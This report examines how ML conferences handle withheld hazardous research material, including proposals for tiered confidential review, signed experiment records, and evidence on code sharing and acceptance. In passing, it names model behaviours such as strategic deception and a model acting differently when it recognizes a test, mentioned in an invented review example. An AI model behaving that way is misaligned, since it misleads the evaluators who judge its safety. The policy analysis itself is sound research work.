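The NeurIPS Code of Ethics includes some advice that favors restriction and some that favors openness. The table uses the wording of the 2026 handbook, where all four clauses appear under the heading "Impact Mitigation Measures".

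| Favors restriction | Favors openness |
|---|---|
| **High-risk models:** Authors should release them "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", for example by making users accept a code of conduct. | **Access to artifacts:** Authors who release artifacts should "make accessible the information required to understand these artifacts", such as code, weights and hyperparameters, so that outsiders can audit them. |
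| **Security flaws:** Authors who expose one should "follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This usually means telling the owner privately first and allowing time for a repair. | **Reproducibility:** Every submission should come with "information sufficient for the reproduction of results described". |

NeurIPS does not rank these clauses in the Code or in the checklist, where question 9 is only whether the research conforms to the Code "in every respect".

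Authors can often satisfy all four clauses. The clause on access applies only to artifacts that they release, so it doesn't oblige them to release anything. For reproducibility, NeurIPS lists a description of the code as one form the information can take. Its standing Code of Ethics page omits that option and starts the list with the code itself, which sounds slightly stricter, but the items on that list are also only examples. Authors who withhold their attack prompts but carefully explain how they wrote them can therefore claim to meet every clause.

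When the explanation is itself hazardous, as when a method section amounts to instructions for making a toxin, a paper cannot be both reproducible and safe to publish. Under the current rules, its authors and reviewers have to decide which matters more.

The Code's statement that "We prohibit circulation of any research work that builds upon or facilitates illegal activity" is weak evidence of a ranking, even though most of the other clauses only tell authors what they "should" do. It comes from a passage on human rights, and taken literally it could rule out a great deal of published research on attacks. That can hardly be the intention, since the Code also explains what authors should do when their papers concern security flaws.

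ACL Rolling Review treats withholding as a question of risk. Item A2 of its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors may want to cite earlier work on reducing such risks, and the examples include "gated release of models", which is listed first, publishing defenses alongside attacks, and monitoring for misuse. NeurIPS gives nearly the same list under its question on broader impacts. At ACL Rolling Review, a "no" with a proper justification is not grounds for rejection. But since the checklist has no question about whether authors release their code, they can withhold it without having to answer "no" or give a reason.

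ICML's guidance gives less support on this point. ICML has replaced *Publication Ethics*, which applied in 2025, with separate documents on research and peer review, but the guidance on risk has barely changed. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors whose work carries direct risks to make a reasonable effort to identify them and provide "a thoughtful discussion including a rationale of their decisions". ICML strongly encourages authors to propose ways of reducing the risks but doesn't expect them to address every speculative misuse of a general method.

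The document contains no rule on gated release or withholding. Withholding is presumably one of the decisions that need a rationale. But ICML also considers code availability when it decides on papers, and it does not explain whether a good safety reason cancels the disadvantage of not releasing code. It refers authors to the NeurIPS Code for a fuller discussion, but that document has the same clauses and does not rank them either.

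### What ethics review can do

At NeurIPS, ethics review is an extra round of review for papers that may breach the Code of Ethics. It works as follows.

1. A reviewer or area chair flags the paper. The review form has a box for safety and security, among other concerns.
2. Ethics reviewers comment on the risks and recommend ways to reduce them. NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to take up to five papers each, with the main round from July 6 to July 20 and an emergency round afterwards.
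3. The authors, reviewers and area chair see the comments, and the authors can respond.
4. The reviewers and area chair take the comments into account in their ordinary deliberations.

At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality. In 2023, NeurIPS left these decisions to the area chairs. It describes such rejections as rare and the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. When it has rejected papers this way, it has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

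Reviewers should request an ethics review only if they are unsure whether there is an ethical problem. NeurIPS tells them to take obvious problems straight to the area chair, such as a paper that fails to discuss dual use (the potential to use the same method for good or for harm). The area chair can ask for a revision in the final version, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it elsewhere. Reviewers should not lower a paper's score before the ethics review and also flag it as a major concern.

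An ethics reviewer could recommend that authors cut a passage or restrict a dataset, but cannot order them to. The recommendation still carries some weight, because NeurIPS expects authors to update the final version in response to comments. Ethics reviewers can also write that the authors were right to withhold something, which may persuade the area chair, but they have no stated power to waive question 4 on the checklist or the access rules for datasets.

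The process is also better at catching authors who release too much than those who withhold too much. It starts when somebody worries about harm, and a paper without its dangerous part gives reviewers less reason to worry. A complaint about excessive withholding will probably come from an ordinary reviewer who can't check the results.

### A worked example

Suppose a group writes 300 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. The aim is to measure how much practical help language models could give someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The group tests ten models and reports their scores, but it withholds the questions because, together with the correct answers, they would amount to a troubleshooting guide. Its checklist might look like this:

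| Question | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes | Section 3 explains how experts wrote and checked the questions. We will test other researchers' models on request. |
| 5. Open access to data and code | No | The questions could help someone make a weapon. We release the scoring code and ten harmless sample questions. |
| 9. Code of Ethics | Yes | We restrict the hazardous material and describe how others can verify the results. |
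| 10. Broader impacts | Yes | Section 6 discusses the benefits of the test and how people could misuse the questions. |
| 11. Safeguards | Yes | We store the questions offline and do not release them. |

The "yes" to question 4 is debatable, since nobody else can run the test. NeurIPS accepts limited access for closed models if researchers can still verify the results, and the offer to test other models follows the same idea. Without that offer, the answer should be "no". Answering "not applicable" to question 11 because the questions are not being released would contradict the authors' reason for withholding them, since in the template that answer means the paper poses no such risk.

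What happens next depends mostly on the track. The paper's main contribution is a benchmark, so it belongs in the Evaluations and Datasets track. That track uses the same template and checklist, with the same reassurance about answering "no", but has stricter requirements. Reviewers must have access to the data, and NeurIPS (2026) treats a failure to provide it as grounds for rejection without review. The paper could therefore be rejected before anyone considers whether its reason for withholding is good.

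A reviewer might agree that the questions are dangerous and request an ethics review. The ethics reviewer could then recommend tighter restrictions than the track allows. NeurIPS anticipates that ethics reviewers may advise on gating, as in its example of a child-safety dataset, but doesn't explain what to do if good advice conflicts with the access rules.

The authors could avoid the problem by changing the benchmark, for example by publishing 200 questions on ordinary laboratory skills as the main contribution and keeping 100 hazardous ones as a private test set. This would fit the track's exception for private test sets, which NeurIPS does not limit to keeping answers out of training data. NeurIPS (2026) also requires the dataset's description file to cover its effects on society, including the risk of misuse and any steps taken to reduce it. However, the public questions would measure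 the danger only indirectly.

If the main contribution is instead a training method that makes a model forget dangerous biology, and the 300 questions only test it, NeurIPS directs the paper to the main track, where data is supplementary. Authors must choose a track at submission because they can't switch later. The exception in question 5 for code that is central to the contribution would be hard to apply here, since the authors can release the method's code.

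Main-track reviewers would treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, with the usual advice about answering "no". They could ask the authors for more sample questions or a finer breakdown of the scores. NeurIPS describes a paper that merits an overall score of 5, or "accept", as having good to excellent reproducibility and "no unaddressed ethical considerations". Withholding the questions makes the reproducibility condition harder to meet and the ethical one easier, so two reviewers could both follow the instructions and reasonably disagree about whether the paper merits a 5.

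### Safety as cover for commercial secrets

Critics can object that a company could call its code dangerous when it only wants to keep it from competitors. The virus benchmark's creators might, for instance, plan to sell the questions as a testing service. Main-track reviewers at NeurIPS have no procedure for finding out. They see a justification of two sentences at most, and because reviewing is double-blind, they don't know who the authors work for. Authors must declare competing interests to readers in the final version, but that comes after the decision, too late for reviewers to consider.

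The objection is weaker than it looks for ordinary code, because the NeurIPS checklist guidelines already accept "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. A company can therefore withhold its code without claiming that release would be dangerous. If it made a false safety claim, it would still have to offer a way to check the results under question 4. The claim might make reviewers more favorable, since they are instructed to reward openness about possible harm. It might also attract publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests that the model is powerful.

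Authors have more to gain from a false safety reason when a real one would allow something that a commercial reason would not. This is true of gated access in the NeurIPS Evaluations and Datasets track, but there NeurIPS does check whether the restriction is necessary.

The track's test for analytical papers without code is useful here too. NeurIPS has reviewers ask whether they can assess the claims without the code, so they don't have to guess the authors' motives, and a false safety claim can't make up for missing evidence. The main track could adopt the same test without much difficulty. It would limit what a dishonest author gains, but it would also count against honest authors when the hazardous details they withhold are the evidence for their claims.

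Reviewers can also compare what is missing with the reason for withholding it. If the virus questions are dangerous, that explains withholding the questions, but not the scoring code or the names of the models tested. NeurIPS already asks authors who can make only some experiments reproducible to state which ones their scripts omit and why. A similar requirement for hazardous material would expose pretexts that don't match what is missing. But a careful company would withhold only the questions and give a plausible reason, and reviewers could not tell whether that reason was true without reading the questions.

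## The case for confidential review of withheld material

A conference could arrange a confidential review of the virus questions. In such a review, a few trusted experts inspect the withheld material, promise not to pass it on, and report publicly on whether it supports the paper. The authors may then claim only what the experts have checked. Ordinary reviewers have to take it on trust that the questions are as dangerous as claimed and that the answer key is right. Two virologists who read the questions could probably check both within days.

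Confidential review by an expert would also help the other two policies. An expert who has seen the withheld material can catch a company that is passing off trade secrets as hazards, and can vouch for honest authors whose results would otherwise look as unsupported as made-up ones.

Some material will be too dangerous, or too closely guarded, to show even to the experts. A conference can still publish papers that withhold such material, but with weaker conclusions. Publishing them on the same terms as inspected papers would give authors little reason to accept an inspection, and rejecting them all would deprive readers of whatever the papers could safely report.

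### Which claims the NeurIPS proposal covers

The most detailed plan of this kind appears in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026), which starts from what it calls an "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure for more consequential claims, but they usually get less when the claim is that a leading AI model is safe enough to release.

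Most of the evidence for this gap comes from company documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index that gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury audited 61 public claims from 12 developers and found that outsiders could directly verify only 21 percent of them from the information released with them. That audit was a proof of concept with a custom scoring scheme. Neither source measures what conference papers, such as those at NeurIPS, disclose.

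The proposal covers "frontier AI safety claims", meaning published statements about the safety of a highly capable general-purpose model that are likely to inform governance, standards or purchasing.

The first concerns the model, which counts as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. (The proposal also lists California's threshold of 10²⁶, which is redundant because any model above it also exceeds the EU's.) A smaller model counts if the paper presents evidence of dangerous capabilities. These include autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication, strategic deception and "CBRN uplift", which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A paper is also in scope if it reports any test for a dangerous capability, whatever the result, because authors could otherwise stay out of scope by never announcing one.

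The other test is whether the claim is normative. "The model refused 94 percent of harmful prompts" is a description. It becomes a safety claim if the paper cites it in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion as evidence that the model is fit to deploy, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards.

These tests leave out much hazardous research. They would cover the virus benchmark, at least if its authors drew a conclusion about whether some model is dangerous. They might not cover a paper reporting that one style of prompt breaks twelve of fifteen chatbots, because such a paper can describe a success rate without recommending anything about deployment. Yet its authors have just as good a reason to withhold the prompts, and its readers have just as much trouble checking the result. A conference that wanted confidential review for hazardous material in general would need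 a broader rule.

### Three tiers of disclosure

A covered paper would include a "claim inventory" that lists each safety claim and the tier requested for it, so a single paper can have claims in all three tiers.

| Tier and label | When it applies | What authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public ("Publicly Reproducible") | Release would not materially raise misuse, security, privacy or legal risks. | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, the exact model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | Anything the evidence supports, as in an ordinary paper |
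| 2. Controlled ("Confidentially Reviewed") | Release would create a material risk, but experts can inspect the material in confidence. | Private access for a panel or approved auditors. The public gets a summary of methods and results, the reasons for redaction, and a statement of what the reviewers covered. | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| 3. Restricted ("Restricted Claim") | Even confidential review is not feasible. | A public statement of the claim and of why neither of the other tiers is possible | Context or description only. The claim cannot support a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. |

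Public disclosure is the default. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider a paper unsuitable for NeurIPS as an empirical safety paper if its central empirical result depends on a restricted claim.

They would add five questions to the NeurIPS checklist:

1. Does the paper make a frontier AI safety claim? Authors who answer no skip the rest, but reviewers should alert the area chair if they find such a claim anyway.
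2. Which tier applies to each claim, and why?
3. Have the authors provided the prompts, the scoring rules, the specification of whoever or whatever judged the answers, and the model version, as the tier requires?
4. What is the scope of each claim? Authors state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which components, such as monitoring, were switched on.
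5. Do all numerical safety claims come with confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty?

The first question takes minutes. A full inventory may take several hours.

NeurIPS would introduce these changes over three years, starting with the questions and the inventory, which ordinary reviewers would assess. This first stage would need no new institution, but in the first year an author could request controlled disclosure before there was a panel to receive the material. Reviewers would then again have only the author's justification to read.

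The panel starts as a pilot in the second year. Its five to seven members serve fixed three-year terms and take at most five papers per conference cycle. The panel meets once after the initial reviews, to decide whether the requested tier is right, and again after the authors revise. If it finds the material harmless enough to publish, it can move the claim to public disclosure. It then writes a statement of 200 to 500 words, printed with the paper, on how well the evidence supports each claim and what caveats apply. Ordinary reviewers still judge the scientific contribution. For material unrelated to weapons, cyberattacks, deception or systemic-risk thresholds, one qualified reviewer may take the panel's place.

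Labels and sanctions begin in the third year. Authors who justify their tier poorly have to revise. If they refuse a change of tier, the area chair treats the claim as weaker in the summary, and the paper carries the "Restricted Claim" label. Requesting confidential review without a good-faith reason leads to rejection and, in the worst cases, to proceedings under the conference's code of conduct.

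### An invented paper, claim by claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented paper about an imaginary model, Frontier-7B. The paper's title says that "constitutional refusal training", which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests according to written principles, reduces CBRN uplift below a critical threshold. The model's name suggests it has seven billion weights, probably too few to pass the compute test, but the paper is in scope because it reports a test of CBRN uplift.

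The paper makes three claims. The main one is that the model stays below a defined level of uplift on 2,400 internal red-teaming prompts written to draw out dangerous help. The authors can't publish the prompts, so they request confidential review. The second is that training raised the refusal rate on a public set of prompts from 71 to 94 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the gain of 19.4 to 26.7 points. (The proposal calls this gain a reduction, apparently by mistake.) Anyone can rerun that test, so the claim goes in the public tier. The third is that 90 days of monitoring the deployed model suggest no escalation in incidents. This claim is restricted, and the authors may mention it only as context.

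For the main claim, the panel receives the full prompt set and its origins, the score for each prompt, the instructions for the models that judged the answers, the reasoning behind the threshold, and access to the exact model version. It finds the claim adequately supported, with three caveats. The judging model disagreed with most human raters on about 8 percent of a 200-prompt sample, and the authors didn't account for that error when calculating the threshold. They tested the model without the software that would let it act as an agent. They also didn't check whether it behaved differently because it recognized a test. The panel asks them to state these limits in the paper.

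A reader learns far more from this than from a line in a checklist. But the 8 percent matters much more if the model scored just under the threshold than if it scored far below, and the example's public summary gives neither the score nor the threshold. The invented panel also misses a larger problem. The main test was run with refusals relaxed and safeguards off, and the example describes no comparison with a model that lacked the training. The result may show that the model isn't very capable at this task, but it doesn't support the title's claim that refusal training reduced the uplift. Panels would have to check the evidence against the paper's title as well as the careful wording in the inventory.

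### Whether NeurIPS leads and others follow

Part of the argument for starting at NeurIPS is that other conferences copy it. Vishwarupe and colleagues claim that ICML, ICLR and ACL all later adopted its 2019 reproducibility checklist, 2020 ethics statement, 2021 datasets and benchmarks track, and 2025 position paper track. The checklist fits this account fairly well, since ICML and EMNLP adapted it in 2020. The position paper track doesn't fit, because ICML had one in 2024 and NeurIPS has acknowledged it as the inspiration for its own.

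They also describe three well-known safety benchmarks as belonging to the NeurIPS family, although their reference list places one at ACL and another at ICML. This suggests that ICML or an ACL conference could go first just as well, but none of it undermines the three tiers.

The proposal is written for the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track, which is for arguments about what the field should do. NeurIPS scheduled decisions for September 24, 2026, but it is unclear whether the paper was accepted. Acceptance would not commit the conference to the policy, because papers in this track are chosen for novel and rigorous arguments, which others are invited to refute. NeurIPS had already set its 2026 submission rules when the proposal appeared, so 2027 is the earliest it could try the checklist questions. It would also have to start requiring the checklist for position papers, since otherwise a company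 could make its safety claim in one without answering the first question.

### Proving that an experiment took place

A panel that inspects 2,400 prompts in July also needs to know that they are the same prompts the authors used in March. Another proposal from May 2026, *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026), would make this possible to check by having authors submit a record of each experiment that they can't later alter or deny. The term "nonrepudiation" comes from computer security, where it means that the sender of a message can't later deny sending it.

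The worry is that results could be fabricated, since anyone can type a plausible table and a language model can produce one in seconds. Artifact evaluation shows that code can run, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

Keita and Homan built a tool, K-Veritas, that works as follows.

1. The author starts the experiment through the tool, by adding a short prefix to the usual command. The experiment's own code stays the same.
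2. While it runs, the tool saves everything the program prints and measures processor, memory and graphics-card activity every second. It also computes a hash of each source file before and after the run. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string.
3. At the end, the tool reduces the whole record to a single hash and sends only that to an outside server. The server signs it with a secret key that the author never holds.
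4. The author submits the signed report. Anyone can check the signature, without an account and without contacting the author.

The guarantee can be written as a formula. Let R be the record of the run, and let the signature σ be the server's signature on the hash of R. If a cheating author presents some other record R′ with a signature σ′, then

Pr[σ′ passes verification for R′, and R′ ≠ R] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

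where ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature and ε₂ the chance of finding two records with the same hash. With current methods both are practically zero, so authors can't change the numbers after the run without someone noticing.

The formula covers only changes to the record, not whether the experiment was honest to begin with. An author could write a script that does heavy calculation and then prints whatever accuracy looks good, and the tool would sign the output. The hardware measurements catch crude versions of this, such as a paper that claims days of training when the graphics card sat idle, but not an author who tampers with the operating system so that it reports false activity. Keita and Homan accept these limits and argue that cheating would at least become harder, since faking a result now takes only a text editor.

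Authors could also run an experiment many times and report only the best result. The tool logs every run made through it, including failed ones, and the report gives the total, but the tool does not record runs made outside it.

The scheme works without release because the signed record still contains the hashes of any files that authors list as withheld. In one published example, someone trained a small language model for 2 hours and 23 minutes and withheld 50 files of training data. Outsiders can't reconstruct those files from the hashes, but a panel that later receives the files can recompute the hashes and check them against the record.

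Withholding code weakens the check on fake experiments, because the surest way to spot a script that merely prints numbers is to read it. For example, one of K-Veritas's own records covers a 1.8-second run that used no measurable processor time and is marked in the report as having too little activity to judge. The source files for that run are available, but if the author had withheld them, readers would have had a valid signature and almost no evidence of an experiment. A signed record is therefore useful alongside confidential review but is a poor replacement for it.

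Keita and Homan would make the records voluntary at first, then expected, and finally compulsory for all empirical papers, over three to eight years. Companies that can't reveal their hardware could submit a minimal version with the final results, times, software versions and random seeds. The public registry held 43 records in October 2026. Keita and Homan invite conferences to begin the voluntary phase but don't name one that has.

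NeurIPS has taken a small step in the same direction in enforcing its rules on AI writing. For its 2026 position track, it limited the use of AI in writing papers to copy-editing and similar minor changes, and required authors to declare how they had used it. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that a detection program flagged so many of the 969 submissions that the chairs no longer considered declarations sufficient. They rejected 178 papers. For another 123, they asked for evidence, such as a version history showing the text before and after AI edits. The chairs expect audit trails like this to become standard. Drafts are much easier to document than experiments, but Keita and Homan apply the same reasoning to results.

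### A precedent from *Science*

Scientific journals have a related model. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, *Science* published a study of how well this software detects toxins redesigned by AI, which may still work despite having unfamiliar sequences. The paper is public, but the sensitive data and code are under tiered access, with stricter conditions for more hazardous material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, manages access. Researchers must identify themselves and explain why they want the material.

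The NeurIPS panel reads the material once, before publication, and everyone else relies on its statement. Under tiered access, qualified researchers can still apply to see the material after publication, so a later critic might find an error that the first reviewers missed. However, more people obtain the material, and someone has to process applications for years.

The two can be combined. The public summary in the Frontier-7B example mentions access for qualified researchers, but Vishwarupe and colleagues leave the procedure blank. An arrangement like the one at *Science* could serve as that procedure, though it suits a journal dealing with one unusual paper better than a conference dealing with many on a fixed schedule.

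### Who would do the reviewing

Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that few people are qualified to judge a test of bioweapons uplift, and that many of them work for AI companies or with them. They would draw the panel from university researchers with no recent funding from a frontier lab, from government AI safety institutes, and from independent evaluators such as METR that don't get most of their money from a single developer. Company researchers could advise on a paper when nobody else has the expertise, but could not vote.

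Panelists must step aside if they have co-written a paper with one of the submission's authors in the past five years, received money from the submitting organization in the past two, hold significant shares in it, or have close family working there. These rules are strict for such a small pool, but they may still miss a conflict of interest on the part of the host. The proposal notes that OpenAI's reports on its models already describe evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is also a candidate to host the confidential reviews. The institute could therefore host the review of a paper that relies on its own tests.

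Anonymity makes conflicts of interest harder to manage. The host would know the authors' names, but the panel would receive a package without them. Panelists can't declare a conflict with authors they can't identify, so the host or the program chairs would have to check the authors' names against the panelists' in advance. Even without names, a panelist with access to an unreleased frontier model will often guess whose it is.

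### Leaks, agreements and cost

Every additional reader could leak the material. Under the proposal, panelists would work inside the host's secure system, which logs their access, and could not keep copies. NeurIPS, the host and each panelist would sign a confidentiality agreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede the risk, but reply that hospitals, governments and software-security teams manage similar risks and that Anthropic already gives outside reviewers private versions of its risk reports. These comparisons show that confidential review is possible, but not how often it leaks.

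The agreements would include termination clauses tied to the paper's publication or rejection, but these clauses need more work. The duty of secrecy would have to outlast the review, because a set of weapons prompts is just as dangerous after a conference announces its decisions.

Under the proposal, authors put the most dangerous material in the restricted tier and show it to nobody. This protects the material but leaves some of the most serious claims unchecked. The rule can then only stop authors from basing strong conclusions on those claims.

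NeurIPS currently lacks the secure systems and legal agreements for this, as the proposers recognize. It has shared confidential submissions with an outside company before, when it ran its 2026 position papers through a commercial AI detector under an agreement that the company would retain no data. An agreement covering attack tools or an unreleased model would be much harder to negotiate, especially across borders, and the host would carry most of the legal liability.

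The pilot would take an estimated 200 to 300 hours of panel time for five papers, or 40 to 60 hours per paper. The estimate is plausible, since Olszewski and colleagues spent about as long on each artifact in 2023. The proposers expect hosts to pay for secure systems and, if possible, to pay the panelists, with the NeurIPS Foundation as a fallback. They name candidate hosts, but none that has agreed.

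Time may be the tighter limit. The proposers say that outside audits of AI systems take weeks to months, which is too long for the NeurIPS review period. The panel would have to do a narrower check than an audit, or start before the paper is submitted.

Five papers is also very few for a conference the size of NeurIPS, though most submissions make no safety claim about a frontier model. If demand exceeds capacity after the pilot, senior organizers would send the most consequential claims to the full panel, give others to a single member, and refer the rest to a host organization under its own procedures. Hosts might apply different standards, so the panel would audit a sample of their statements. Authors could not choose their host. But "Confidentially Reviewed" could mean review by seven experts or by one, so readers would have to read the statement as well as the label.

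### Whether companies would take part

An AI company can avoid both the panel and the label by publishing its safety claim on its own website, so the main effect of the policy might be fewer industry papers at NeurIPS.

Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a corporate report lacks, and that regulators notice the difference. They add that it is informative if a company can't show its evidence even to a confidential panel. The reply is persuasive for research papers, such as one on a new training method, but weaker for claims that a particular model is safe to release, which companies normally make in their own reports on launch day. The proposers' main recent example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They discuss a technical report, a partly redacted risk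 assessment and two outside evaluations, none of which a NeurIPS rule would have covered.

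## Whether papers without code fare worse in review

Most authors who withhold material today have no confidential panel to vouch for them, so their papers are judged by ordinary reviewers alone. The best available evidence on how these papers fare comes from studies of papers that lack code for any reason. On average, papers without code are accepted less often, by about 3 to 11 percentage points depending on the conference and on what the researchers counted as sharing. Nobody has established how much of that difference the missing code causes.

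### Checklists from four language conferences

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) is the largest study of checklist answers. Dodge had helped design the checklist. It covers 10,405 anonymous responses from EMNLP 2020, EMNLP 2021, NAACL 2021 and ACL 2021, along with the decision on each paper and, for NAACL and ACL, the reviewers' scores.

Authors said they provided code for 46 percent of submissions. Reviewers at NAACL and ACL rated how well others could reproduce or verify each paper's results on a scale from 1 to 5. Papers with code averaged 0.30 points (about 8 percent) higher than papers without it, the largest gap for any item on the checklist.

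This 8 percent describes the reviewers' opinion of a paper's reproducibility, and it would be a mistake to read it as a difference in acceptance. Magnusson and colleagues describe the acceptance rates with and without code as nearly the same. A short calculation shows how near. Code accompanied 45.9 percent of all submissions and 47.5 percent of accepted ones, and the conferences accepted 39.4 percent overall, including papers for Findings, a companion publication to the main program. So

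P(accepted, given code) = 0.475 × 0.394 / 0.459 ≈ 0.41

and the same calculation for the other papers gives 0.38. At ACL 2021, papers with code even had a slightly lower acceptance rate than average, though the difference was within the margin of error.

Reviewers evidently noticed missing code, but it had little to do with their final recommendations. The acceptance rate rose with the reproducibility score, though much more slowly than with the overall score.

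Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist had higher acceptance rates. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped papers by their number of "yes" answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance between the groups (r² = 0.53). The exception was the 664 papers with "yes" for every item, whose acceptance rates were 3 to 10 points below the average for their conference. The researchers suspect that some of these authors ticked every box to get through the form. If so, reviewers paid little attention to the checklist when judging papers, and answering "no" honestly probably hurts a paper's chances less than authors fear.

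Withholding data may affect acceptance more than withholding code. Papers that presented new data had an acceptance rate of about 37 percent, 5.1 points lower than other papers. Nearly one in eleven of them neither shared the data nor described how the authors had collected it, and the conferences accepted 28.9 percent of those. The missing description may account for much of that low rate, since it left reviewers with very little to assess. Authors who have to withhold a dataset can usually still describe it.

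All of these figures rely on authors' own reports. Authors who planned to release code later answered inconsistently, some with "yes" and some with "no". If some of the reported code was missing, as at NeurIPS 2019, the "with code" group included papers that had none, and the comparison probably understates the real difference.

### Evidence from the machine learning conferences

Pineau and colleagues found that papers submitted to NeurIPS 2019 with code received higher scores from reviewers. The p-value was below 10⁻⁸, so the association is very unlikely to be a coincidence. They did not report the size of the difference, and it could be small. With 6,743 submissions, about 40 percent of which had code, a gap of one seventh of a standard deviation between the average scores would be enough to produce that p-value in a simple comparison.

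They also reported that "yes" answers to many checklist questions were associated with higher acceptance rates, and no question showed the reverse. But they warned that it was too early to rule out other explanations, such as the paper's topic or what reviewers expected.

At ICML 2019, 36 percent of submissions and 43 percent of accepted papers had code at submission, according to figures that Magnusson and colleagues cite. ICML accepted 22.6 percent of submissions that year, so its acceptance rate was about 27 percent for papers with code and 20 percent for papers without.

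ICLR's public records cover the longest period. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compared about 28,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. ICLR accepted 43.96 percent of papers with supplementary material, code or data, and 32.54 percent of those with none.

| Conference | What counted as sharing | Accepted with it | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2019 | Code at submission | 27 percent | 20 percent |
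| EMNLP 2020 and 2021, NAACL 2021, ACL 2021 | Authors' statement that they provided code | 41 percent | 38 percent |
| ICLR, 2017 to 2025 | Any supplementary material, code or data | 44 percent | 33 percent |

The ICLR gap is the largest but also the hardest to interpret. A paper may have counted as sharing even if the only upload was extra proofs. The comparison also pools nine years, so a gap could appear just because sharing and acceptance were both more common in the same years.

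Papers can be accepted without code. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, used a language model to look for public code for accepted papers. For 2025, they found training or test code for 51 percent of accepted papers at ICLR, 49 percent at NeurIPS and 44 percent at ICML. They think these figures are slightly too high. About half of the papers accepted at these top conferences therefore never release working code, though some of them are theoretical and have none to release.

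### How often reviewers ask for code

In a survey, NeurIPS 2019 reviewers often said they wished they had code, but that doesn't show how often they complained about missing code in their reviews. Anyone could count such complaints at ICLR, where reviews are public, but there does not seem to be a large published count for recent years, or a study of what happens to a paper after a reviewer asks for code.

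Hicsonmez and his colleagues report a small sample from their own work as area chairs at CVPR and ECCV, two leading computer vision conferences, between 2024 and 2026. Of the 74 submissions they handled, 16 came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, both to express appreciation for the effort. Among the other 58 papers, one reviewer complained that there was no code "for verification". A number of reviewers asked when the authors planned to release it.

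This is a tiny sample from a neighboring field, and the area chairs call it incomplete and skewed by topic, but it suggests that reviewers care more about the promise of code than the code itself. Hicsonmez and his colleagues add that reviewers sometimes treat such promises favorably, even though many repositories still display "code coming soon" a year later. If so, an author who says the code will never be public could do worse than one who promises to release it and doesn't.

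### Why the gap may not be an effect of code

An alternative explanation is that strong research groups write better papers and are also more likely to share code, since they have more staff, finish earlier and have tidier software. Jung and colleagues found that ICLR papers submitted at least a week before the deadline also had a higher acceptance rate than average, as did papers whose authors posted them on a public preprint site. Early submission is unlikely to sway reviewers, so it presumably reflects how well prepared the authors were, and uploading code may do the same. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational, but they also advise authors to share resources to raise their chances of acceptance.

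Papers without code often leave out other things too. At the four language conferences, only 29.8 percent of these papers fully reported the checklist's measures of computing use, and 21.2 percent reported none. Nearly a fifth did not explain how they measured performance. A reviewer who gives such a paper a low reproducibility score may be reacting to these omissions, and might have given the same score with the code included.

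The raw figures may also understate the effect of code. Company authors at NeurIPS 2019 supplied less code at submission than academics but had a higher acceptance rate, which raises the acceptance rate of papers without code as a group.

A conference could run an experiment to find out whether code affects acceptance. With the authors' permission, it would hide the code from the reviewers of a randomly chosen half of the submissions that include it. The two halves would be alike on average in everything else, so the code would explain any difference in acceptance beyond chance. The difference at the language conferences was about 2.5 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of that size, the organizers would need roughly 6,000 papers in each half, and only the very largest conferences receive that many.

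Some authors would also object to having their code hidden. The organizers could instead give each paper two sets of reviewers, one with the code and one without, and accept it if either set approved. NeurIPS did something similar in 2014, when it had two groups independently review a tenth of its submissions to see how often they agreed.

Without an experiment, researchers can compare closely matched papers. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) did this for a different question, whether a paper benefits when a reviewer uses AI to help write a review. It paired ICLR 2024 submissions that had similar topics, reviews and scores, but only one of each pair had received an AI-assisted review. Receiving one raised the acceptance rate by an estimated 3.1 percentage points on average and 4.9 points for borderline papers.

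A study could pair papers that have code with papers that don't, matching them on topic, year, type of experiment and the authors' past record. It should not match them on score, because code may improve a paper's chances by raising its scores, and matching on score would hide that effect. Matching only accounts for what researchers can measure, though, and nobody has a good measure of how careful a group is. The study could also look at what happens when authors provide code during the discussion. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) includes a public dataset of how scores changed at ICLR 2024 and 2025, which researchers could combine with the public comments.

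### What the gap could mean for a borderline paper

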